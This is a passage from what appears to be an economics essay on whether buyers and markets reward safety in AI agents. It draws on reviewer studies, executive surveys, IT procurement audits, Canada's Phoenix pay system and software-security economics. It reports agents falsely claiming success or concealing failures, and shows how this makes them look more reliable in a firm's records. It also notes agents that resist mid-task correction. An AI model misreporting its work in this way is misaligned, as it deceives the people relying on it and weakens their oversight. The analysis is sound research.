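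About half of the deployed agents served the firm's own employees. Interviewed teams often chose to start with employees because mistakes did less harm and staff were available to catch them. Using agents internally keeps many of the losses inside the firm, which reduces the externality problem. This effect will matter less as firms move agents into work for customers, who already made up 40 per cent of users.

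### Whether people catch hidden faults

Human review is the most common safeguard in these deployments, and its value depends on whether reviewers notice an agent's mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. They assigned each participant six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent before handing in the work.

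They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished work at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but much of this effort could not have exposed the fault. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, recognised what it meant in 30 of those and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways.

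People who often delegated work to agents were no better at finding defects than people who seldom did. Programming skill helped more. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of defects and beginners fixed 17 per cent, though the groups had only seven and six people respectively. Participants also improved from 28 per cent in the first three tasks to 51 per cent in the last three, after seeing the results of their earlier work. Telling reviewers what they missed may therefore be an easy way to help them improve, although practice could also explain the change.

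Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra time went to repairing the defect rather than finding it, but a firm that judges an agent by hours saved will still tend to discourage slower, more careful reviews.

Visible failures made people more careful, though perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a task with an obvious fault, participants fixed 12 of 24 such defects. When one correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive. If the pattern is real, people will check the most reliable agents least, which is a particular problem for rare failures.

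The 39 per cent is not a general rate for human review. Success ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. The exercises were short, and Dissanayake and colleagues planted the faults themselves. The rate may be higher for professionals reviewing code they will have to maintain, and lower for people reviewing thousands of unfamiliar lines.

Any rate below 100 per cent has an awkward consequence for a firm that compares agents by its own records. Suppose two agents each get 50 out of 1,000 tasks wrong. The first admits 40 of these failures, while the second admits none. If reviewers catch 39 per cent of the failures that an agent does not admit, the results look like this:

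| | Agent that admits most failures | Agent that admits none |
|---|---|---|
| Failures it admits | 40 | 0 |
| Other failures that reviewers catch | 4 | 20 |
| Total failures in the firm's records | 44 | 20 |
| Failures that nobody notices | 6 | 30 |

The second agent appears to fail less than half as often, although it leaves five times as many errors in the finished work. Better reviewing can at most close the gap in the records, and only if reviewers catch everything. The firm could largely solve this problem by counting admitted failures separately. Reviewers found four unadmitted failures by the first agent and 20 by the second, which correctly indicates that the first is more honest.

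Experienced developers also rely on imperfect checks. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. The researchers and twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, which sells coding agents. The developers put effort into supervision, for instance by listing things an agent must never delete, agreeing a plan with it and breaking the work into small pieces. But they rarely watched an agent while it worked.

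Many developers took shortcuts when they reviewed the results. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimmed summaries of what had changed. They also tended to trust the agent most on subjects they knew little about. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Another felt safer when two different agents gave similar answers, which is reassuring only if the agents have different weaknesses.

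These shortcuts make sense for small tasks, but tests by definition miss silent defects. Trusting the plan also means trusting that the agent followed it. Tang and colleagues found that misreporting was common among the failures that programmers complained about. Firms may therefore depend on a model's honesty every day without having compared models for honesty.

Some developers in the interviews were much stricter. One read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions based on that developer's understanding of the code. Developers generally checked changes to important existing systems more closely than prototypes, as a sensible firm would want. One also said that redirecting an agent partway through a task did not bring it back on course, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Users clearly notice when an agent is hard to correct,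 because it takes up their time, and a company that fixed the problem could use that to sell its agent.

### What executives report

Business surveys have larger samples, but most of their sponsors sell products or advice related to the answers. McKinsey, for example, advises firms on adopting AI. In its August 2026 survey, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 40 per cent of respondents at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller companies, the share stayed at 22 per cent. The share of respondents who saw any effect on operating earnings did not rise, and about a fifth said running costs had limited their use of AI. Managers in that position are likely to face growing pressure to show a return.

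The same survey found that 32 per cent of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with coding agents. A firm that does this saves the purchase price, but it has no outside supplier to blame for hidden faults, and its own reviewers have to find them.

IBM published three relevant surveys in 2026. It sells AI systems and tools for governing them, so it benefits if executives are both keen on agents and worried about controlling them. For the November survey, IBM (2026) and the research firm Oxford Economics questioned 1,667 executives responsible for AI. Three-quarters said governance, risk or compliance delayed action by AI, and 73 per cent had defined where human oversight was mandatory. Sixty-one per cent said their rules on who or what may make decisions were clear and consistently applied.

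Delays on this scale show that firms do not put quick returns above everything else, but they are weaker evidence of which risks the firms are examining. A review that holds up an agent for a month might test whether it reports its failures, or might only confirm where it stores personal data. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) gives an even higher figure from OneTrust, another seller of governance software. In that survey, 96 per cent of respondents said that governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project, so even one minor complication would count.

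IBM also identified executives whose organisations reported stronger results from AI. They were nearly four times as likely as the others to say they could quickly pause, adjust or redirect AI systems without disrupting operations. They were also more likely to say AI outputs could trigger actions autonomously, at 96 per cent against 40 per cent of the others. This suggests that control and performance can reinforce each other for firms that deploy agents, because a firm that can stop an agent can risk letting it do more.

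That is an attractive finding for the market's defenders, but I would not put much weight on it without better evidence.

 

The executives rated their own organisations, and those in the stronger group gave themselves about 95 per cent on almost everything, including how they redirect money and reinvest savings. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore reflect how confident the executives were. The question was also about the firm's ability to halt its systems, which depends on its software and staff as well as on the model's corrigibility.

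The October survey is more relevant to whether firms put a figure on risk. According to *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026), the polling company Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. IBM (2026) reported that 98 per cent had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, but only 37 per cent had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance. Without such an estimate, a manager writing a business case has no official figure to set against the savings.

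Only 13 per cent of these firms required independent assurance or certification for AI from their suppliers and partners, and 21 per cent continuously monitored the risk from such AI. This is the clearest sign in any of the surveys that buyers are not demanding evidence of safety. Many more buyers would have to require certificates like AIUC-1 before such certificates could influence what developers build.

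When firms wanted to deploy AI faster than their governance allowed, 56 per cent carried on within agreed risk limits and 33 per cent waited. Carrying on could be reasonable, depending on how firms set the limits. Eighty per cent of executives said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year, but only 40 per cent of those organisations changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. IBM defined incidents broadly, from agent failures to data exposure, so many may not have required such a change.

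Agent incidents seem to be common. In June, IBM (2026) reported on a survey of 2,000 technology executives, whose organisations had an average of 54 incidents requiring human correction in a year. About 17 per cent of these, or roughly nine per organisation, took more than four hours to contain. Over a third of those serious incidents exposed data or breached security.

If these figures are roughly right, firms learn about many failures from experience, and 59 per cent of the executives named security and compliance concerns as top barriers to using more agents. That supports the view that buyers respond to harm they can see. But firms can't learn much from these incidents about the risk of a loss large enough to threaten the company, because an agent can cause many small incidents and no disasters, or the reverse. IBM, which sells AI controls, also reported that organisations which build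 controls into their AI systems had 25 per cent fewer incidents. The controls may not explain the difference, because well-run organisations probably have better controls and fewer incidents anyway.

Firms may have become less willing to let agents act alone during 2026. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat, which asked whether organisations let agents change live systems after automated tests, without human review. Among respondents at organisations using autonomous agents, the share saying theirs already allowed some such changes or was working towards it within a year fell from 75 per cent in July to 56 per cent in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20 to 42 per cent.

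Many of the 56 per cent only intended to allow unreviewed changes. The 32 per cent that already did allowed them only for particular low-risk agents or changes. The fall is also doubtful, because VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of self-selected readers and panel members, with 140 respondents in August. Between the same two months, reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31 to 59 per cent. Organisations are unlikely to have adopted a tool that fast, so part of both changes may be due to differences in who answered. Plumb did find a similar fall, from 88 to 61 per cent, among respondents with the final say over AI purchases, which makes a real change somewhat more likely.

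In the August survey, 61 per cent of respondents whose organisations tested agents or other AI features before release had seen at least one pass the tests and then fail customers within the past 12 months. Pilots clearly miss important failures, though in these cases the firm found out within a year. Asked which reliability investment would grow most, 30 per cent chose human review and 11 per cent chose safety and policy evaluation, which tests whether an agent refuses when it should and avoids harmful output. Respondents could pick only one, so the 11 per cent figure does not measure how much firms already spend on such evaluation. But it fits the interviews, in which teams added human oversight more readily than they investigated the underlying model.

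### What buyers can find out about safety

At the end of 2025, a buyer comparing AI agents on safety would have found little public information. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents and asked the companies behind them for corrections. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as safeguards, test results and outside testing, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries.

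The gaps were largest for products aimed at businesses. Information was missing for 66 per cent of entries on agents for company workflows, against 44 per cent for agents built into chat products. One would expect the opposite if business customers pushed developers hardest for evidence of safety.

Staufer and colleagues found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and documented outside testing for only three. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself, rather than on the model it ran on. Nearly all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a buyer could often read the developer's report on the model. But tools, memory and permissions can change what a model does, so the buyer would still have to guess how well that report applied to the agent.

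Information about stopping an agent was somewhat better. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four, including IBM's watsonx, could run autonomously with no documented way to stop them. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. A firm that has to halt all its agents to correct one will hesitate to do it, however corrigible the model is.

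Missing documents do not prove that a safeguard or test is missing. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents themselves, and only four companies gave substantive comments. A large customer can ask for test results under a confidentiality agreement, but smaller firms have less power to do so, and results shared privately do not help other buyers compare products.

Developers publish what purchasing departments routinely ask for. Of the 30 agents, 25 had a documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or the information security standard ISO 27001. HubSpot, for example, listed its compliance certificates and said that an outside company had tested its agents' defences against intruders, but did not publish the method or results. If customers asked as routinely for rates of false reporting, developers with good figures would have a reason to publish them, and buyers could become suspicious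 of those that did not. The lack of such figures suggests that few customers ask, although developers may also lack a test they trust.

### What the surveys leave out

None of these surveys reports how many buyers compared agents on honesty, corrigibility or tail risk before choosing one. They also don't report how often firms rejected or dropped an agent for making false claims about its work, or what firms would pay for an agent that made fewer false claims. The interview outline for *Measuring Agents in Production* included the question of who suffers when safety fails, but it was among the last topics, which interviewers covered only if they had time.

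A survey could measure how much buyers value honesty in agents by offering them a choice between two that complete the same share of tasks. One falsely claims success in one task in 100, and the other does so in one in 1,000 but costs more. Researchers could raise the second agent's price until buyers switch to the first, which would show how much extra they would pay for honesty. They could then repeat the test with different buyers, describing the same agents using only the figures from a typical pilot. A large drop in the extra amount would mean that buyers value honesty but cannot see it in pilot figures. A small amount in both tests would mean that better measurement alone is unlikely to change what they buy.

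## What buyers of information technology did about quality they could not measure

Agents are too new for anyone to know how buyers will treat them over many years. But firms and governments have bought information technology (IT) for decades, and they faced a similar difficulty, because they could easily compare suppliers' prices but might wait years to learn how good the work was. Their contracts, and the audits that followed when things went wrong, give some idea of whether buyers reward only what they can measure.

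### What large firms put in their outsourcing contracts

*IT Outsourcing Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Fitoussi and Gurbaxani, 2012) tested Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask theory on 55 contracts in which firms outsourced some or all of their IT operations. The theory predicts that a client with a goal that is hard to measure will limit rewards for what it can measure, so that the vendor does not shift effort away from that goal. In 2005 the researchers approached 291 firms that had outsourced IT for at least a year, and 42 took part. The median revenue of those 42 was $8.9 billion. Their most senior IT executives rated the importance of nine objectives from 1 to 5 and listed the performance measures in each contract.

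Fitoussi and Gurbaxani treated an objective as measurable if a contract could include a direct measure of success. Cutting IT costs met this test, but improving IT quality did not, because vendors can game the available figures. A vendor judged on how fast it answers requests can take shortcuts, and one judged on user satisfaction may please the surveyed users at the expense of everyone else. They accept that the classification is partly subjective. Still, 47 per cent of the contracts included some measure of IT service quality, compared with 65 per cent that measured reductions in IT costs.

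The more a client cared about quality relative to cost, the less likely its contract was to include a measure of cost reductions. Each extra point on the five-point scale cut the odds by about a third. For example, a 65 per cent chance of including a cost measure would fall to 56 per cent if the client rated quality one point higher, and to 46 per cent if it rated quality two points higher. The calculation holds the importance of cost-cutting constant, so a weaker interest in saving money does not explain the result. But it covers only 51 contracts, and the true effect could be anything from almost nothing to a halving of the odds. The data also show only whether a contract included a measure, not how much money depended on it.

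This result supports both sides. The multitask problem must be real if large firms design contracts around it. Fitoussi and Gurbaxani point out that if cutting costs made quality easier to improve, clients should instead rely heavily on cost measures. The clients behaved as if the two tasks in the two-task model competed. But they also seem to have given up an incentive for savings in order to protect quality they could not measure well, which buyers who ignored unmeasured quality would not do.

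It is less clear whether their precautions worked. Clients who cared more about quality used more measures, about 1.7 extra for each point by which quality exceeded the average objective in importance. Several measures are harder to game than one, and clients with more of them were also more willing to measure costs. Yet for each additional measure, clients rated the vendor about 0.1 points lower, on a five-point scale, on meeting their expectations for quality. Fitoussi and Gurbaxani suggest that a vendor who can no longer take shortcuts will score lower on each measure, even if its work improves overall. Another possibility is that clients added measures to the contracts they expected to be difficult.

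A long list of measures can still miss something important. The paper describes a contract between Xerox and the vendor EDS that measured many goals in detail but had no measures for some less tangible ones that mattered to Xerox. Some years later, Xerox felt that EDS had put too little into the unmeasured goals.

### When the lowest price wins

The US Department of Defense has a purchasing method called "lowest price technically acceptable", in which officials set minimum requirements and buy the cheapest offer that meets them. A supplier gets no credit for exceeding the minimum. The main alternative is a trade-off process, which lets officials pay more for a better offer.

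Suppose two companies bid to protect a military network and both meet the minimum requirements. One asks for $10.0 million, and the other asks for $10.4 million but would prevent an extra $1 million in expected losses from intrusions. Officials could choose the second company under the trade-off process, but the lowest-price method requires them to choose the first. A firm that buys the cheapest agent with a safety certificate uses much the same method. The certificate may keep out the worst agents, but it gives developers no reason to exceed the standard.

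In December 2016 Congress told the Pentagon to avoid the lowest-price method, as far as practicable, for IT services, cybersecurity and other work that depends on specialist knowledge, and for protective equipment such as body armour. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Department of Defense Lowest Price Technically Acceptable Contract Awards* (2025) cites the Congressional Research Service, which reported that Congress was concerned the Pentagon might be cutting prices without regard to other factors and buying cheap products that could endanger troops. The research service also warned that the method might sacrifice long-term value for short-term savings, which is close to the worry about judging AI agents by their first-year ROI.

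The law, as Congress amended it a year later, allows the method only under eight conditions, which are meant to limit it to purchases where price leaves out nothing important. Among other things, officials must be able to describe the minimum requirements fully, expect little or no value from exceeding them, and need little subjective judgement to compare offers. They must also determine that the lowest price reflects costs over the product's whole life.

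The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated in *Defense Contracting* (2018) that the Pentagon used the method for about 26 per cent of competitively awarded contracts and orders worth $5 million or more in fiscal 2017, with a margin of error of 6.7 percentage points. Some of these purchases were natural gas and ordinary laptops, where paying for higher quality would have achieved little.

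But the Air Force also used the method for a $21.6 million order for IT services, including cybersecurity, at a European base. Officials said they understood these services well after buying them for more than 15 years, and that every bidder had already qualified under a broader contract. That defence is reasonable for routine work but weaker for preventing rare intrusions, because years without a serious one are little evidence of how a cheaper supplier would cope.

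GAO looked closely at 14 lowest-price purchases. Officials on all 14 had considered whether it was worth paying for more than the minimum, but officials on only one had considered whether the lowest price reflected lifetime costs. Officials on eight said the lifetime-cost condition did not apply to their purchase. The Pentagon had not yet put the new conditions into its regulations, so officials were not breaking any rule, but they seem to have skipped the condition most likely to make them account for later losses.

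Buyers rarely used the method for large IT contracts even before the new regulations. GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2017) found it in only nine of 133 contracts for IT and support services worth at least $10 million in the first half of fiscal 2017. The nine included contracts for telephone maintenance and mail sorting. GAO's *Federal Contracting* (2019) found that civilian agencies used the method less than the Pentagon did in fiscal 2018. Officials at those agencies said that purchases of $5 million or more were generally too complex for it. Professional buyers therefore seem to have understood that price alone is a poor guide to complicated work.

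In 2010 GAO found that officials using the trade-off process struggled to write meaningful criteria for judging quality and needed more time and better judgement. They chose a lower-priced offer nearly as often as a costlier one with a higher technical rating. The share of new contracts above $25 million that used the lowest-price method grew from an estimated 26 per cent in fiscal 2009 to 36 per cent in fiscal 2013. According to the Congressional Research Service, some observers connected this growth with tight budgets. If they are right, pressure to save money led buyers to give more weight to price, as the crowding-out argument predicts.

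The DoD Inspector General later examined 29 lowest-price contracts to see whether officials were following the new rules. Nine lacked the required written justification, and four should not have used the method at all. None of those four was for IT services. One was a $295 million Navy contract for ship repairs. Staff had planned to weigh price against other factors but switched to the lowest-price method, partly to save time and reduce the risk that a losing bidder would protest. The contractor then supplied too few workers, and the project fell behind schedule. The Navy modified the contract 41 times, and ten of those changes added work.

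In another of the four, the Air Force told every bidder for a weapons-development arrangement worth up to $46 billion to submit the same price of $1,000, so the bidders could not compete on price. The Air Force later reviewed the contract and maintained that the method was appropriate. The Pentagon also could not accurately count how often it used the lowest-price method, which Congress had restricted, because 24 of the 78 contract actions that its database labelled as lowest-price had used a different method.

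The 29 contracts were not a statistical sample, so they do not show how common such mistakes are. More importantly, the audits and the GAO reports document how officials chose suppliers but do not measure any quality lost as a result. Officials can get good or bad work whether or not they follow the rules. The Navy bought similar repairs for another ship at about the same time through the trade-off process. Comparing the results of the two purchases would have been useful, but the inspector general cited the second only to question the Navy's choice of method for the first.

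### Spending in a hurry

Federal IT projects that agencies paid for at the end of the fiscal year provide more direct evidence on quality. Many agencies lose any money they have not spent by then. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that federal procurement spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of it, and that year-end IT projects had substantially lower quality ratings.

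In an earlier version of the paper, Liebman and Mahoney (2013) used ratings for $130 billion of IT projects and reported that year-end projects were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to rate below the central value. One agency could carry unused IT money into the following year, and it had neither the year-end rush of spending nor the drop in quality.

These results are evidence about haste. They don't show that agencies neglected quality because they could not measure it, since the government had quality ratings for the projects. Some projects may also have scored badly because they were low priorities that agencies would not have paid for earlier in the year. If the one exempt agency is a fair guide, letting agencies keep their money for longer would improve quality even without better measurement. A firm that wants its managers to buy agents more carefully might likewise start by giving them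 more time to show a return.

### Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2009 the Canadian government began to replace the 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 federal employees. It expected to save about C$70 million a year, mainly by employing fewer pay advisers, the specialists who process pay and correct errors. The new system, Phoenix, went live in 2016. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) called the project an "incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight".

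The Treasury Board had approved C$155 million to build and introduce the software. In 2012 IBM, the contractor, estimated the cost at C$274 million. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, did not ask for the other C$119 million. Instead, the executives running the project worked with IBM to shrink the project to fit the budget. They removed or postponed more than 100 important functions, assigned fewer staff, and cut the time between the two stages of the launch from seven months to two. They also skipped or weakened most of the checks that might have stopped the launch.

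| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Functions needed to process pay | Auditors reviewed 111 of the 984 planned functions and found 30 missing at launch |
| Tests of individual functions | About 20% of the other 81 failed, and the department did not retest them |
| Test of the whole system | The department did not do one before launch |
| Pilot in one department | Executives cancelled it because of major defects and a lack of time to reschedule |
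| Outside review of readiness | Executives approved the questions and the interviewees, who were all project staff |
| Running the old system in parallel | The consultancy Gartner recommended it, but executives did not consider its report before launch |

When Phoenix went live, it lacked some functions, including the ability to process requests for retroactive pay. About 51 per cent of employees had errors in their pay on 19 April 2017. By the end of June 2017, overpayments and underpayments totalled more than C$520 million.

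The later costs far exceeded the amount the department had avoided asking for. The Government of Canada's *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25 ($ millions)* gives a total of C$937.5 million for that year. Excluding what it describes as regular pay work, the figure is about C$771 million, 11 times the yearly saving that Phoenix was supposed to produce. In *Fixing Phoenix payroll problems cost Ottawa $5.1-billion, says federal official*, Duggan (2025) reports that a senior official put the total cost of fixing the problems at C$5.1 billion. The government is now replacing Phoenix with a system called Dayforce. The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) gives a preliminary estimate of more than C$4.2 billion for the replacement.

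An extra C$119 million in 2012 might not have prevented all of this. The new central pay office was falling behind before Phoenix arrived, largely because many experienced advisers had not moved there. The government's pay rules were also complicated, and a later study concluded that the government should have simplified them first. Public Services and Procurement Canada (2018) accepted the auditor's recommendations and acknowledged that the project's scope and complexity had been vastly underestimated. Phoenix is famous because it failed, so it cannot show how often cutting tests ends this badly.

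Phoenix is only partly a case of neglecting what nobody could measure, because the project executives knew about many of the defects. The deputy minister who headed the department did not. Six days before the launch, the executives told him that everything was ready and left out the serious problems. Summary reports rated other government departments as ready, although the checklists behind the reports described significant problems, and officials could not explain how they had calculated some of the ratings. Better tests would not have helped much unless someone independent of the project had reported the results to the deputy minister.

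The executives also ignored bad news about the savings. They expected each pay adviser in the central office to handle 200 employees' files at first and at least 400 with Phoenix. In July 2015 the advisers could handle only about 150 each, fewer than the average of 184 before the government centralised the work, but the executives left their forecast of the benefits unchanged. Firms can make the same mistake with agents, so even the measurable savings in a business case may be wrong.

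By the time the warnings came, it was hard to return to the old pay system. In January 2016 officials told the heads of other departments that delaying Phoenix would leave too little money and too few pay advisers to keep the old system running. As part of its plan to save money, the government had cut about 1,200 adviser positions, which also made the old system a weaker alternative to Phoenix.

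IBM does not seem to have lost much business. PIPSC, a union representing federal employees, said in 2026 that the company had received more than C$650 million in total, after an initial contract of C$5.7 million that the government repeatedly amended. IBM had given the department a much higher estimate before the cuts, so the payments are not evidence that it cheated. But they do show that a customer who depends on a system may have to keep paying the supplier after an expensive failure, which weakens the threat of lost sales on which the reputation argument relies.

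The government has learned from some of its mistakes. It plans to run Phoenix and Dayforce together until every department has moved, a kind of precaution it rejected in 2016. But the Auditor General of Canada found that the government was slow to simplify the pay rules and was still deciding how to measure Dayforce's savings. In January 2026 the government also shortened the schedule by about three years, partly to avoid the cost and complexity of running two systems for so long.

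### How far this applies to agents

The outsourcing clients were mostly large, experienced firms, and each could set terms for its vendor's work. A single buyer of an agent has little influence on how the developer trains the model, so Fitoussi and Gurbaxani's findings apply better to companies that set up agents for a particular customer. Such a company decides what permissions the agent has and when a person reviews its work, and the customer can choose not to base payment solely on hours saved. But a customer new to buying agents may not know which qualities need this protection, and even Xerox left some out.

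The defence officials' best argument for buying on price was their long experience with the same service. Buyers of AI agents lack that experience, and many would struggle to meet the conditions that Congress set. Few can fully describe the minimum honesty they would accept, and an agent that exceeded that minimum would often be worth paying more for. Public bodies could sensibly adopt Congress's conditions as a test in their purchasing rules for AI. However, the audits did not measure lost quality, so they cannot show how much harm buying agents on price would do.

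Testing is a bigger problem for agents than it was for Phoenix because a model update may change how an agent behaves even if the deployer has changed nothing. A payroll program normally follows the same rules until somebody changes it.

Retesting also lowers the measured return. In the earlier example, agent A costs $500,000 a year and saves $1.0 million after costs, an ROI of 200 per cent. Suppose the developer updates the model four times a year and a thorough test costs $50,000. Testing after every update reduces the ROI to 114 per cent, while testing once a year reduces it to 173 per cent. A manager whom the firm judges by ROI therefore has a reason to test less often.

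A contract could let the buyer keep the old model until it has tested the new one. This only postpones the problem, because developers eventually stop supporting old models. The Phoenix team faced the same problem at a slower pace. Its underlying software was due to lose the supplier's support in 2018, and the department had not planned an upgrade.

Agents are in one important respect easier to test than a national payroll or an outsourced IT department, because a firm can give an agent a thousand old invoices, compare its answers with what staff paid, and repeat the test after each update. Buyers may therefore learn about agents much faster than they did about earlier technology, at least for ordinary errors. But old invoices will not show whether an agent would obey an order to stop or how it would behave in a rare emergency.

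The lesson about deadlines needs the least adjustment because it depends more on the buyer's schedule than on the product. Managers who must show savings by the end of the year have a reason to skip tests and cut staff early, whatever they are buying. A firm that keeps its experienced staff until an agent has worked well through several model updates can still go back to the old process, but paying for both the staff and the agent in the meantime lowers its first-year ROI.

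## Whether the software market rewarded security

Outsourcing clients and governments could negotiate their own contracts, but most software buyers take the same product as everyone else, largely on the vendor's terms. Firms usually buy access to AI models the same way, so software security is probably the closest precedent for agent safety. It costs money to supply, buyers can hardly see it, and they notice it is missing only after something has gone wrong.

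### A market for lemons

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how good products can disappear from a market when only sellers know which ones are good. His example was used cars. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) illustrates the problem with a town that has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 lemons worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they offer the average value, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price. Once buyers notice that only lemons are for sale, they offer $1,000.

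The market does not always collapse this way. If the owners of good cars would accept $2,400, they will sell as long as at least 70 per cent of the cars are good, because the average car is then worth at least $2,400. But even then, a good car sells for the same price as a lemon, so nobody earns anything by improving a car.

Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, used Akerlof's theory to explain why bad security products tend to drive out good ones. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Moore applied it to software in general. Buyers have no reason to believe vendors' claims about security, so they won't pay extra for it, and vendors have little reason to invest in it.

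They add that in many cases even the vendor does not know how secure its software is. Akerlof's theory fits this case less well, because good cars leave the market in his theory only when their owners know what they are worth. If nobody knows which programs are secure, good and bad ones stay on sale at the same price. Vendors still gain nothing by improving security, but making them reveal what they know no longer helps, because somebody first has to find out how secure the software is. AI developers may well know how often their agents make false reports, because they can count these in their own tests, and still know very little about rare disasters.

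Anderson also doubted that the people choosing products were serving their employers' interests. Managers often buy from a famous supplier even when they know the product is poor, because they are less likely to be fired if it fails. A manager who thinks this way may choose a famous developer's agent even when a less famous developer's agent has better safety figures.

### Why being first paid better

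Anderson's other argument applies even if buyers can judge security perfectly. Many programs become more valuable as more people use them. The first copy is expensive to make, later copies cost almost nothing, and switching is costly for customers. These features tend to leave one dominant firm, so entering the market early is extremely important.

Suppose the firm that dominates a new market will earn $100 million. A vendor has a 70 per cent chance of becoming that firm if it releases a flawed product now, but only a 30 per cent chance if it first spends six months on security. Waiting is worth $30 million on average, and releasing now is worth more unless the flaws would later cost the winner over $57 million.

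Anderson therefore thought it was perfectly rational for a vendor to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". A company building an operating system also had to attract programmers to write applications for it, and strict security made their work harder. He used this to explain why Windows 95 and 98 had little security. Anderson and Moore write that once platform vendors dominate a market, they often switch to excessive security to lock their customers in.

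If this argument holds for AI, good safety tests will not be enough while developers race to dominate a market. The race may be less extreme than it was for operating systems, because a firm can often switch the model behind an agent more easily than it could replace Windows on all its computers. Switching gets harder once an agent has built up memory, permissions and connections to the firm's other systems. Developers also need to please the programmers who build agents on their models, and those programmers may dislike a model that often stops to ask for approval.

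### Selling first and fixing later

Releasing a flawed product is not always a bad deal for customers. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a vendor that can release a program early and fix its faults later with small updates called patches. Writing a patch costs about the same however many customers receive it, so a vendor with a larger market has more reason to release early with more bugs.

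For example, suppose removing a flaw before release would delay a program by a month, and a month's use is worth $10 to each customer. A later patch would cost $500,000 to write, and each customer would suffer $3 of harm before receiving it. With 10,000 customers, the delay costs $100,000 and patching costs $530,000, so waiting is better. With a million customers, the delay costs $10 million and patching costs $3.5 million, so releasing now is better.

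In the model, a monopolist releases its software later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), an earlier version of the work, added a competitor. The firm whose product customers valued more released earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but the early release and better patches gave customers more value. The number of flaws in a new product is therefore poor evidence that the market has failed.

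The argument for releasing early depends on patches arriving before the flaws do much damage. An AI developer can also correct a fault for all its customers at once, but an update will not restore records that an agent has deleted. The argument is therefore strong for agents that make small, reversible mistakes and weak where there is a small chance of severe harm.

Vendors seem to compete on how fast they repair flaws. Several vendors often share a flaw, for instance because they use the same code, so researchers can compare their responses. *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005) estimated that competition from vendors of similar products brought patches forward by 52 days on average, and attributed this to customers penalising slow vendors. A patch from any affected vendor can also reveal the flaw to attackers, and this threat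 brought patches forward by about 24 days. Vendors with 10 per cent higher sales of a product patched about 2.5 days earlier. The published version, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010), also found that both pressures sped up patches.

This is good evidence for the market's defenders, because it shows competition improving one part of security. But customers can easily compare vendors on patching speed, since patches have release dates and anyone can see which vendor was slower to fix the same flaw. Customers cannot compare products by the flaws that nobody has found.

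The effect of competition also varies between markets. Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, studied web browsers, which are free to users and earn money from advertising. An earlier version of the study, covering 2007 to 2016, found that vendors patched faster when a few firms held more of the market, although the effect was smaller when one firm was too dominant. More competition therefore does not reliably improve security, even the part that customers can see.

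Public disclosure of flaws also made vendors fix them more quickly, according to research that Anderson and Moore describe. Attacks increased, but the number of reported vulnerabilities fell over time. Publishing agents' failures might similarly lead developers to fix them faster, though publishing a way to make an agent misbehave also helps people who want to misuse it.

Customers still had to install the patches. Microsoft fixed a serious Windows flaw in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry ransomware used it to attack more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the fix. Cloud software largely avoids this problem because the vendor runs the software and can install patches itself. *Patching the Cloud* notes that such a vendor also bears a larger share of the costs of defects than one whose customers run the software themselves. Most leading AI models run on their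 developers' computers, so developers can correct them quickly and have some extra reason to do so. A firm that deploys an AI agent still bears its own losses, such as a payment to the wrong supplier, unless a contract or a court shifts them.

### What a flaw costs the vendor

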